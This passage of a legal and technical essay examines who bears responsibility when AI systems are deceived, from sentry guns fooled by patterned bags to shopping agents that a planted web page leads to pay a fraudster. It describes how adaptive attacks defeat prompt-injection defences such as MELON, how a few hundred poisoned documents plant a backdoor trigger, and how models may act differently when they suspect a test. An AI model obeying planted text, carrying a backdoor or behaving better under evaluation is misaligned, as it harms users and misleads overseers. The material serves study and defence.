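Any of this would be hard to prove, because the adversary can collect the bags or remove a pattern as soon as it has worked, and the deployer controls the weapon's records. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique. If a backdoor makes a weapon fire at one particular building on one particular day, the adversary almost certainly wanted that result. A general loss of accuracy is much weaker evidence of intent. Deployers therefore have a reason to keep good logs, although those logs could also reveal their own carelessness.

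### Would careless deployers escape?

Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to countermeasures that it could foresee and identify. This could reward a deployer for not looking for them. An army that never tests its guns against strange patterns will identify very few countermeasures, and it could then blame its mistakes on the enemy's ingenuity.

The limit works only if it depends on what a reasonable deployer would have found, rather than on what this one happened to know. The turtle experiment dates from 2017, so no army can now claim surprise that such patterns exist, even if it couldn't have predicted the one it met. It can plan for the general danger by keeping guns away from markets or making sure that somebody can stop them. Kwik's example of poisoned data supports this, since a deployer that recklessly used unsafe data is easier to blame than one that took every reasonable precaution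 and still missed a well-hidden backdoor.

A careless deployer might also argue that the adversary's trick, not its carelessness, caused the deaths. CCDCOE describes a case where a similar argument might succeed. One state mistakenly aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood. Its enemy thinks the missile is heading for a military site, so it hacks the missile and redirects it towards the same neighbourhood so it can accuse the first state of a war crime. Because the hack changed where the missile landed, the original mistake didn't cause the deaths. On one view of the law, the first state then hasn't breached its duty of precaution. The second state hasn't launched an attack either, because it controlled the neighbourhood, though it has violated the residents' right to life.

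That argument shouldn't help a deployer whose guns shoot people with patterned bags. In the missile case, the hack would have caused the deaths whether or not the first state had checked its target properly. At the market, the bags trigger the guns because the guns have a weakness, and if reasonable testing or supervision would have prevented the shooting, the deployer's carelessness is one of its causes. Kwik illustrates the point with a tank crew that obeys a stranger's radio message to fire on its own side. Most people would blame the crew, and a deployer whose guns can be fooled by an equally crude trick deserves much the same judgement.

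### Would ordinary camouflage become an attack?

The opposite worry is that a test based on foreseeable harm covers too much. Hiding a soldier usually causes no new violence, so the test wouldn't normally count camouflage alone as an attack. Smoke is harder to classify. If soldiers lay smoke around a tank parked between two blocks of flats, they can foresee that a guided bomb may miss the tank and hit the flats. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik says a smokescreen isn't in itself an attack. But in his longer article he gives smoke as an example of random drop, which his table classes as an attack if the harm is reasonably foreseeable.

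His own reason for shifting the duties suggests how to distinguish the two cases. A pilot can usually see smoke and decide not to drop the bomb, whereas a deployer often can't see that a bag carries a pattern. In the smoke case, the deployer also chose to bomb a tank beside some flats, knowing that bombs sometimes miss, so the residents were already at risk. The shoppers at the market faced no such risk until the adversary gave them the bags. Smoke that only spoils an attack already under way is therefore closer to Boothby's parry, while a pattern that creates a new target is closer to an attack.

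Some cases will still be unclear, such as when soldiers release the smoke after the bomb has started falling. Treating this as an attack would matter less than it seems, because saving the tank and its crew would count as a military advantage and the soldiers would have to take only the precautions that were feasible in those few seconds. Whether or not the smoke was an attack, they would still have a duty to avoid parking the tank between the flats if they could.

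## Who is responsible in civilian life

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order a dishwasher part. One of the pages the agent reads contains hidden text stating that buyers must first send a $400 deposit to an account. The agent pays, the part never arrives and the fraudster disappears.

In civilian life, everyone can agree who the criminal is, whereas the two sides in a war may dispute which of them is the attacker. But the user will rarely find the criminal, so the practical question is whether the loss should fall on the user, the company that runs the agent (the deployer) or the developer of the model inside it.

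### The attacker who only published text

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorised access to a gate that is either up or down. The attacker in the dishwasher case writes on his own web page, which an agent with permission to browse and pay then reads, so he never goes through a gate. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna concludes that such an attack can succeed without anybody exceeding their authorised access.

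Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that prompt injection can be illegal access. He mainly considers users who write prompts that get a chatbot to bypass its restrictions. He compares this to SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data. Lawyers already regard SQL injection as unauthorised access.

The comparison with SQL injection fits a planted page less well, because the SQL attacker sends text to the victim's server, whereas the agent fetches the page itself. That difference isn't decisive, since few lawyers would excuse someone whose page exploits a flaw in any browser that opens it just because the victims came to him. A more important difference is that such an exploit defeats a technical barrier, whereas nothing in the software stopped the agent from paying. Training a model not to obey planted text might count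 as a barrier, but Kilovaty finds it hard to tell when an AI restriction is a real barrier and when it is only a "speed bump".

The act also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer. Khanna questions whether ordinary sentences qualify. "Information" seems broad enough to include them, but damage is harder to show because it means harm to data or systems, and the payment system worked properly.

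Khanna wants Congress to extend the act to people who make an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. That could also catch the many website owners who plant nonsense instructions to keep data collectors away. Security researchers have reason to worry too. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar report in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that 23 AI experts called for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

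Fraud law fits the case better because it covers lying for money and doesn't require the liar to log in to anything. The American wire fraud statute applies to schemes that use interstate communications to obtain money by false pretences, even if the schemes fail. The claim that buyers must pay a deposit is a false pretence.

It may matter that the lie deceived only a machine, as it does for perfidy. English courts used to hold that nobody could deceive a machine. Parliament dealt with this in the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements submitted to a device that responds without human involvement. Germany created a separate crime of computer fraud in 1986 for a similar reason. A bare command such as "send $400 to this account" is harder to treat as a false statement because it states no fact, but a prosecutor could argue that it falsely implies the user gave the order.

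### What the user can get back

How the agent paid may matter more to the user than what the attacker did. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US consumer accounts, presumes a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments. This applies even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. If the $400 came from a bank account, the user has therefore probably lost it.

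A lawyer quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money* says courts might treat prompt injection like stolen credentials, which would help the user. But she says nobody knows yet how a standing instruction to an agent fits into Regulation E. The fraudster never held the credentials, so a bank could argue that the user's own agent made the payment.

A user who pays by credit card is in a better position. The payment may still count as authorised, but American law lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, such as the dishwasher part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes how the card issuer can pass the loss for an unauthorised charge to the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant. If the dispute over the missing part follows the same route and the merchant has vanished, the merchant's bank presumably bears the loss. Cryptocurrency, which one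 of the real fraudulent pages asked for, usually offers no similar way to recover the money.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims of fraudulent bank transfers up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that these rules assume that a human was deceived. If the fraudster deceives only an AI agent, the payment may still be legally authorised, even though the consumer exercised no judgement at the time. In that case, neither payment law nor product law may cover the loss.

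An American user may be able to cancel the purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that the electronic transactions law in 49 states lets customers reverse some errors in automated transactions, and that contracts can't remove this right. The right is of little use if the seller has disappeared.

Better records won't settle who pays. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), an agent buys a shirt after its user has told it not to. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, and the AI company can show the instruction not to buy. Both records are accurate, but they don't determine who bears the cost. A white paper quoted in State of AI found that federal and most state regulators in the United States had issued no specific guidance on consumer payments by agents.

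### Negligence when a stranger commits the crime

The user may sue the deployer for negligence. The user must usually prove that the deployer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. The deployer's obvious defence is that a criminal caused the loss.

That reply sometimes works, because courts can treat a stranger's crime as breaking the chain of causation. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, a defendant whose conduct was negligent because someone was likely to act in a certain way isn't excused when someone does, even if the act is a crime.

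An English case from 1948 shows the same principle. A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court made the decorator pay, because theft was the very thing he should have guarded against.

A company whose agent reads strangers' web pages and can use a payment card has to guard against instructions planted in those pages. If it took no precautions, the fraudster's crime is a poor excuse. But the user must first show that the company was careless. The decorator wouldn't have had to pay if he had locked the door and the thief had broken it down.

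*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a similar argument from developers, that a user broke the chain of causation by talking the model out of its restrictions. The developer would have to prove who the user was and what the user did, and possibly that its own safeguards were sufficient. The argument is weaker when a third party planted the text, because the user suing over the $400 did nothing wrong.

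A bigger obstacle is that American and English courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses unless the parties had a contract or some other close relationship. The user has a contract with the deployer but may have none with the developer if the deployer buys access to the model and builds the agent around it. The deployer can then be much easier to sue, even if the developer's mistake was worse.

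### When the danger became foreseeable

Kai Greshake and colleagues described attacks that use text planted in web pages in February 2023. The security group OWASP has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language models, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem would probably never be fully solved, as Khanna reports. By July 2026, security companies had found live web pages containing instructions for agents to send money. A court might forgive a company for missing the danger in early 2023, but it would have less reason to forgive one that released an agent with a payment tool in 2026.

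*Acting with AI* (2026) considers the objection that holding someone responsible for a harm may rest on a legal fiction if nobody could foresee exactly how the harm would happen. A developer can't predict which error a model will make, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take.

This argument is stronger for a strange, spontaneous error than for the dishwasher fraud. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, so the decorator could be liable without knowing which thief would come. Nobody could have predicted the exact sentence on the page, but researchers had warned that planted text could lead an agent to pay a fraudster. *Acting with AI* also observes that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care but doesn't show how to divide the fault between several parties.

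### What reasonable care costs

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, only that part counts.

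Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100,000 purchases a year from sellers its users have never paid before. Planted pages divert one in 5,000 of these purchases, at $400 each, so 20 thefts cause $8,000 in losses. Asking users to confirm these purchases costs two cents each in delay and lost sales, or $2,000 in total. If users catch 15 of the 20 thefts, the check prevents $6,000 in losses, and a deployer that leaves it out is careless. Confirming another 900,000 purchases from familiar sellers would cost $18,000 and save nothing if the thieves are always new sellers.

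*The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will argue that even large risks from AI agents are small compared with their benefits. Hand's formula doesn't support this argument because *B* is the burden of a single precaution, such as a confirmation screen, and adding one doesn't require society to give up shopping agents.

Payment companies are already specifying some of the precautions that care requires. According to the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Goodwin also recommends pausing payments that involve unusual merchants or amounts. Following a card network's rules protects a company from the network's fines, but customers can still sue it.

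Khanna sees a precedent in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers' data from SQL injection. He would likewise require deployers of agents to take reasonable precautions against planted text. Guess ran the vulnerable website, so the precedent applies more clearly to deployers than to model developers. The match is imperfect because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection but, as Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* notes, not prompt injection. A deployer therefore isn't careless merely because it lacks a complete fix, though it can be careless to give a vulnerable model a payment card with no spending limit.

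### Court cases and contracts

*Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) describes two of the best-known disputes about automated agents, neither of which concerns planted text. In one, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. In the other, Amazon sued Perplexity over purchases made by Perplexity's browser agent. The Air Canada ruling suggests that a deployer can't blame its software as if it were a separate person, but it doesn't show who is responsible when a criminal deliberately causes the error.

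AI suppliers can also face claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. The court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The decision would help the user with the dishwasher only a little, because it just allowed the case to continue and discrimination law has its own rules about who is liable.

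Contracts may determine who bears these losses more often than judges do. Goryachev cites an insurance industry report which found that AI suppliers' standard contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. Suppose a small deployer pays a developer $1,000 a month and refunds 50 users who each lost $400. The deployer has paid out $20,000 but can recover at most $12,000, even if the developer was entirely to blame. Goodwin notes that large merchants can make the agent's provider accept the risk of disputed purchases, while smaller ones often lack the bargaining power.

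### The European Product Liability Directive

A user in Europe may not have to prove carelessness, because the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

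The directive's preamble, in the version published by the Council of the EU, lists AI providers as manufacturers. The directive also covers makers of defective components, so a user could claim against both the company that built the agent and the developer of the model. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If a company builds such a model into a paid agent, the company is liable for the model's defects, rather than the people who gave the model away.

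A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and according to the preamble, a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective. Warnings don't cure a defect, so a defective agent would still be defective if it came with a notice that it may make mistakes.

Article 13 doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. This goes further than section 449, because the victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer should have guarded against the crime. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the payment. The manufacturer also can't limit its liability to the victim by contract, so a cap of 12 months' fees has no effect against an injured consumer.

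Yet the directive probably doesn't cover the $400. It compensates for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and the preamble states that purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. The same planted page could have very different legal results depending on what the agent did:

| What the planted text makes the agent do | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
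| Pay a fraudster | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Delete family photographs that have no backup | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| Delete a company's customer records | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Switch on a heater that burns the kitchen | Yes |
| Send private messages to a stranger | Not for the privacy breach itself, though data protection law may apply |

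In both cases marked "yes", the user would still have to show that the agent was defective. Courts can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely.

A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence won't help with prompt injection, which is well known in the industry. The lack of a complete remedy matters more to whether the product was defective in the first place. A manufacturer could argue that the public can't expect perfect resistance to prompt injection, and the user could reply that the public can expect a company not to connect a model with a known weakness to a heater.

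A manufacturer that can still update its software is liable if failing to do so makes the product unsafe. If a newer model resists planted text much better, leaving customers with the old one could lead to expensive claims, although the directive says that a better product doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective. The European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency have set out when companies must fix a known vulnerability at once and when they may wait, according to Freshfields, which connects this guidance to product liability.

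### Late national laws and a missing directive

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

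National rules will differ somewhat. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and several other countries keep it. If a state is late in adopting the directive into national law, a victim can't sue a private company directly under the directive and may for now have to rely on older national law.

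Claims for the $400 would still depend on contract, payment rules and ordinary negligence. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

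### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to covering prompt injection. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its list of threats includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Developers must take measures that suit the risks, so the article doesn't require perfect resistance.

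A shopping agent is probably not high-risk. The law reserves that category mainly for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Kokalari's answer is therefore little help to the user who lost $400.

Even high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). Once the article applies, a breach could also help injured people in court, because under the Product Liability Directive courts presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm.

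### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The developer controls how the model is trained and can protect every deployer at once by improving it. In the public competition, some models resisted planted text far better than others, so developers' choices matter. A user can't inspect a model before trusting it with a payment card, and a small deployer may not be able to test one properly. If developers paid for the losses, they would have a stronger reason to compete on how well their models resist planted text.

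The deployer decides what the model is allowed to do. A weakness that produces a silly summary in one product can let an attacker empty a bank account in another, and the developer may not know about either product. Even the best models sometimes follow planted instructions, so deployers would need spending limits and confirmation screens whatever the developer did.

Suppose an agent opens a planted page that tells it to pay as much as its limit allows. With invented numbers, the expected loss from each such visit is:

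| | Spending limit of $2,000 | Spending limit of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys 5% of the time | $100 | $10 |
| Model obeys 1% of the time | $20 | $2 |

The loss falls to $2 only if both companies act. If the developer always paid, the deployer would have little reason to lower the limit. If the deployer always paid, the developer would have less reason to improve the model, though deployers could still press for improvement by buying from a competitor.

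This favours sharing the loss between the companies, but the user shouldn't have to work out the shares. The deployer could refund the $400 first and then recover part of it from the developer if the model was much worse than others available at the time. British banks already divide the cost of refunds for fraudulent transfers, and the Product Liability Directive lets a victim claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then pursue the others. Legislators could extend that approach to money lost when agents are deceived. They would also have to protect deployers from contracts that cap the developer's share at a trivial amount.

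A user can be at fault too, for instance by switching off a confirmation screen after the agent explained what it was for. But trusting an agent to shop shouldn't by itself count as carelessness, because the deployer sold it for that purpose.

Dividing the loss requires knowing why the agent paid. *Acting with AI* would use the log of the interaction as the main evidence, which the deployer will often hold. A deployer that kept no log, or won't produce it, should bear the whole $400.

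## Testing a system against an adversary who wants it to fail

A deployer is easier to blame if reasonable testing would have revealed the weakness, so it matters what testing can reveal. Most tests measure average error, the share of ordinary inputs that a system gets wrong. An adversary is interested in worst-case error, which is how often the system fails on the input the adversary chooses. For a system *f*, the two quantities are:

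$$\text{average error}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[f(x)\text{ is wrong}\right]$$

$$\text{worst-case error}=\max_{a\in A}\;\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[f(a(x))\text{ is wrong}\right]$$

Here *D* is the range of ordinary scenes and *x* is one of them. *A* is the set of changes the adversary can make, such as adding a patterned bag, and *a*(*x*) is *x* after one such change.

Suppose a sentry gun's software is right about 99.9% of ordinary scenes. It makes about 10 mistakes in 10,000 scenes, and nobody can predict where. An adversary who has found a pattern that fools the software can put it in every scene, and the software may then be wrong almost every time, as the classifier was with the patterned turtle.

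Running more ordinary tests doesn't solve this. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A gun that handles 3,000 scenes without a mistake therefore probably has an error rate below 0.1% on similar scenes. But if no one in those scenes carried the adversary's bag, the result gives no upper bound on how often the gun will fire at people who do.

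Testers have to attack the system themselves, but they can't try everything in *A*. The worst attack they find shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed collection of known attacks. It is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it on another model. But a real adversary can study a defence and design an attack to beat it (an adaptive attack). A developer may also have trained its model on the attacks in the collection, or on similar ones.

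In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from talking a model out of its restrictions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself, rewarding it when it came closer to success. They also held an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. They allowed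 plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how little computing power it would take.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
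| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate program to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate program to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request | 76% to 95% |

With a fixed set of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Attackers can adapt to a defence once they know how it works, as tests of MELON showed. MELON runs the agent normally and records which tools it uses, then runs the model again on the same outside text with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. A summary shouldn't require sending an email, so if the model tries to send the same email both times, the instruction probably came from the outside text. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because some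 of them happened to work only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attacking program full details of MELON, it soon began writing text that told the model to ignore the planted instruction if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

These rates come from attackers with a lot of computing power and useful feedback. For example, the attack on programs that flag suspicious text used the programs' confidence scores, which a stranger planting text on a web page would rarely see. So the 96% rate doesn't predict how likely a malicious email is to fool an agent. Nasr and colleagues also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table doesn't rank them reliably. They think flagging programs are still worth having because they stop crude attacks.

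In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison is uneven because there were hundreds of people and only one program, but a popular product also has to withstand attacks from hundreds of people.

### Success within several attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so some developers report the chance of at least one success within a set number of attempts. In July 2026 Anthropic published such figures for its model Claude Opus 5. The test covered 28 scenarios and used 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to Gray Swan's public competition, chosen because they had worked on many models. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

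If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

With *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, this gives about 3.0%, 1.5 times the figure Anthropic reported. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even 0.15% per attempt would give 2.2%. The gap also appears for other models in the test and is widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts, as reported | Within 15 attempts, if independent |
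|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. As an invented example, suppose attacks work 6% of the time in one scenario out of 30 and never in the other 29. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario, which raises the average over all 30 to 2.0%. Repeated attempts add less than the formula predicts because most of them are made in scenarios where no attack works.

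The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for a persistent attacker. After 200 attempts, equal odds would give a 33% chance of success, but in the uneven example the overall chance can never exceed 3.3%. The uneven case is better than equal odds for most deployers, but worse for any whose product resembles the weak scenario. A deployer can't tell which group it belongs to from an average of 0.2%, so it needs the results for each scenario.

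Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on a computer's graphical interface show this unevenness. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios while the model was using extended thinking, its mode for longer reasoning. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. If the attacker had had equal odds in every scenario, it would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

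### The same model in different settings

Attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded far more often on a graphical interface than in a restricted coding environment. According to VentureBeat, which took the figures from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, attacks in the coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. On the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

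A company that read only the coding result might have let the same model operate an employee's desktop. Zero successes in 200 attempts also doesn't rule out a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

The 78.6% is probably a share of scenarios, since it equals 11 out of 14 and Anthropic's later test of the same kind had 14 scenarios. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the attacker seems to have faced a few scenarios where nothing worked.

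How well newer models resist attack still depends on the setting. In coding tasks without safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, slightly fewer than the 0.56% against Opus 5. When the models used a web browser, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, eight times the rate for Opus 5. Anyone choosing between the two would need to know what the agent will be used for.

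Anthropic's strongest set of extra safeguards checks what the model reads and blocks dangerous actions. With it switched on, no browser attack succeeded against either model in 129 scenarios. By the rule of thumb, attacks might still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios if attackers had the same ten attempts at each.

### Why developers' figures are hard to compare

In the test with 15 attempts, the best model from another developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5% against 2.0% for Opus 5. The gap is large, but Anthropic helped to build the test, ran it and published the results. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference should have favoured the competitors. But people originally developed the attacks against particular models, and a model that took part in the competition is likely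 to look worse, so Anthropic warns against comparing its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the rest.

Tests described as "adaptive" also vary widely in strength. For the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker practised on the same scenarios against older models, and its attacks were then tried on Opus 5. This is harder to pass than a fixed list of old attacks, but easier than a test against an attacker that has studied Opus 5 itself. Anthropic had previously reported on a live contest in which people attacked its latest model, but the contest for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the results came out. Human attackers might well have found more successful attacks, judging by the experience of Nasr and colleagues.

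A score may describe a combination of models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a later release, explains that a safety filter can pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, and that the prompt injection tests include this. Of the 29 browser attacks counted as successes against Fable 5.1, 21 succeeded against a fallback model, which was Opus 4.8 in 20 cases. It makes sense to test the combination because users will meet it too, but the score isn't directly comparable with one for a competitor's model that has no fallback. A filter meant to make the product safer can also leave it more exposed to planted text.

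Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, researchers' readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced something it did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The audits examined general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes the results. An agent that suspects a test might read a planted email more warily than it would in real use, and the published attack success rates would then be too low.

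### Why a backdoor can pass every test

Testers can find signs of all the attacks described so far by searching, but they may find almost no sign of a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

An attacker may need few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

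A set of 250 poisoned documents was enough for every model size the researchers tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers had reason to expect bigger models to be harder to poison, since these train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison.

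The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but the models' writing stayed coherent without it.

In further experiments, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that it rarely reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This is a serious problem for testers, because automated attacks on language models work by selecting the attempts that come close and refining them. If a near miss gets the same response as any other input, the search can't identify which attempts to refine.

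Testers are also very unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. Suppose it is a random string of ten lower-case letters, of which there are about 141 trillion. A tester who tried a different string in each of a million prompts would have about one chance in 141 million of hitting it. The trigger for a weapon's AI system might be a mark painted on a vehicle, which test images are no more likely to contain by chance.

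The experiments have limits. The largest model was small by current standards, and a developer might prevent a simple misbehaviour like producing gibberish by removing gibberish from the training data. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor. But the team got a similar result with a more worrying backdoor, planted during the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model still refused these requests in normal use but complied when the trigger was present.

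A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. Records of where the training data came from and who labelled it would be better evidence.

### How armies review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't specify how to test the weapon, and each state reviews its own weapons. It doesn't bind the United States, which conducts reviews under its own policy.

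The ICRC's commentary says that reviewers should consider a weapon's normal or expected use and needn't foresee every possible misuse. Deception by an enemy isn't misuse, which is something the weapon's own side does. Enemies normally try to deceive weapons, so a review that ignores deception leaves out part of normal use. A manufacturer would therefore have a poor argument if it claimed that firing at a patterned bag fell outside normal use.

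A weapon doesn't automatically become illegal when someone finds a pattern that fools it. An Article 36 review covers the circumstances in which the weapon would be used, so a reviewer could approve a gun for guarding an empty stretch of coast but not a town with a market.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires testing to show that such systems work as intended in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". It defines failures to include those caused by decoys, false signals and tampering with suppliers, which would cover both a dummy launcher and poisoned training data. But the directive doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or specify how much time or access the people playing the enemy must have, so an office could meet the requirement with a week of testing against last year's decoys.

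The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for more demanding work. Its GARD programme studied how to protect machine learning from deception and produced public tools for testing defences against attacks. In 2025 it began another programme, SABER, to build a team that would attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. Programmes like these can train testers, but they don't require the office buying a particular weapon to use those testers.

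A treaty could impose such an obligation on every state that joined it. In November 2026 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Decisions at the conference require consensus, so a single state can block them. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed during the last night of talks.

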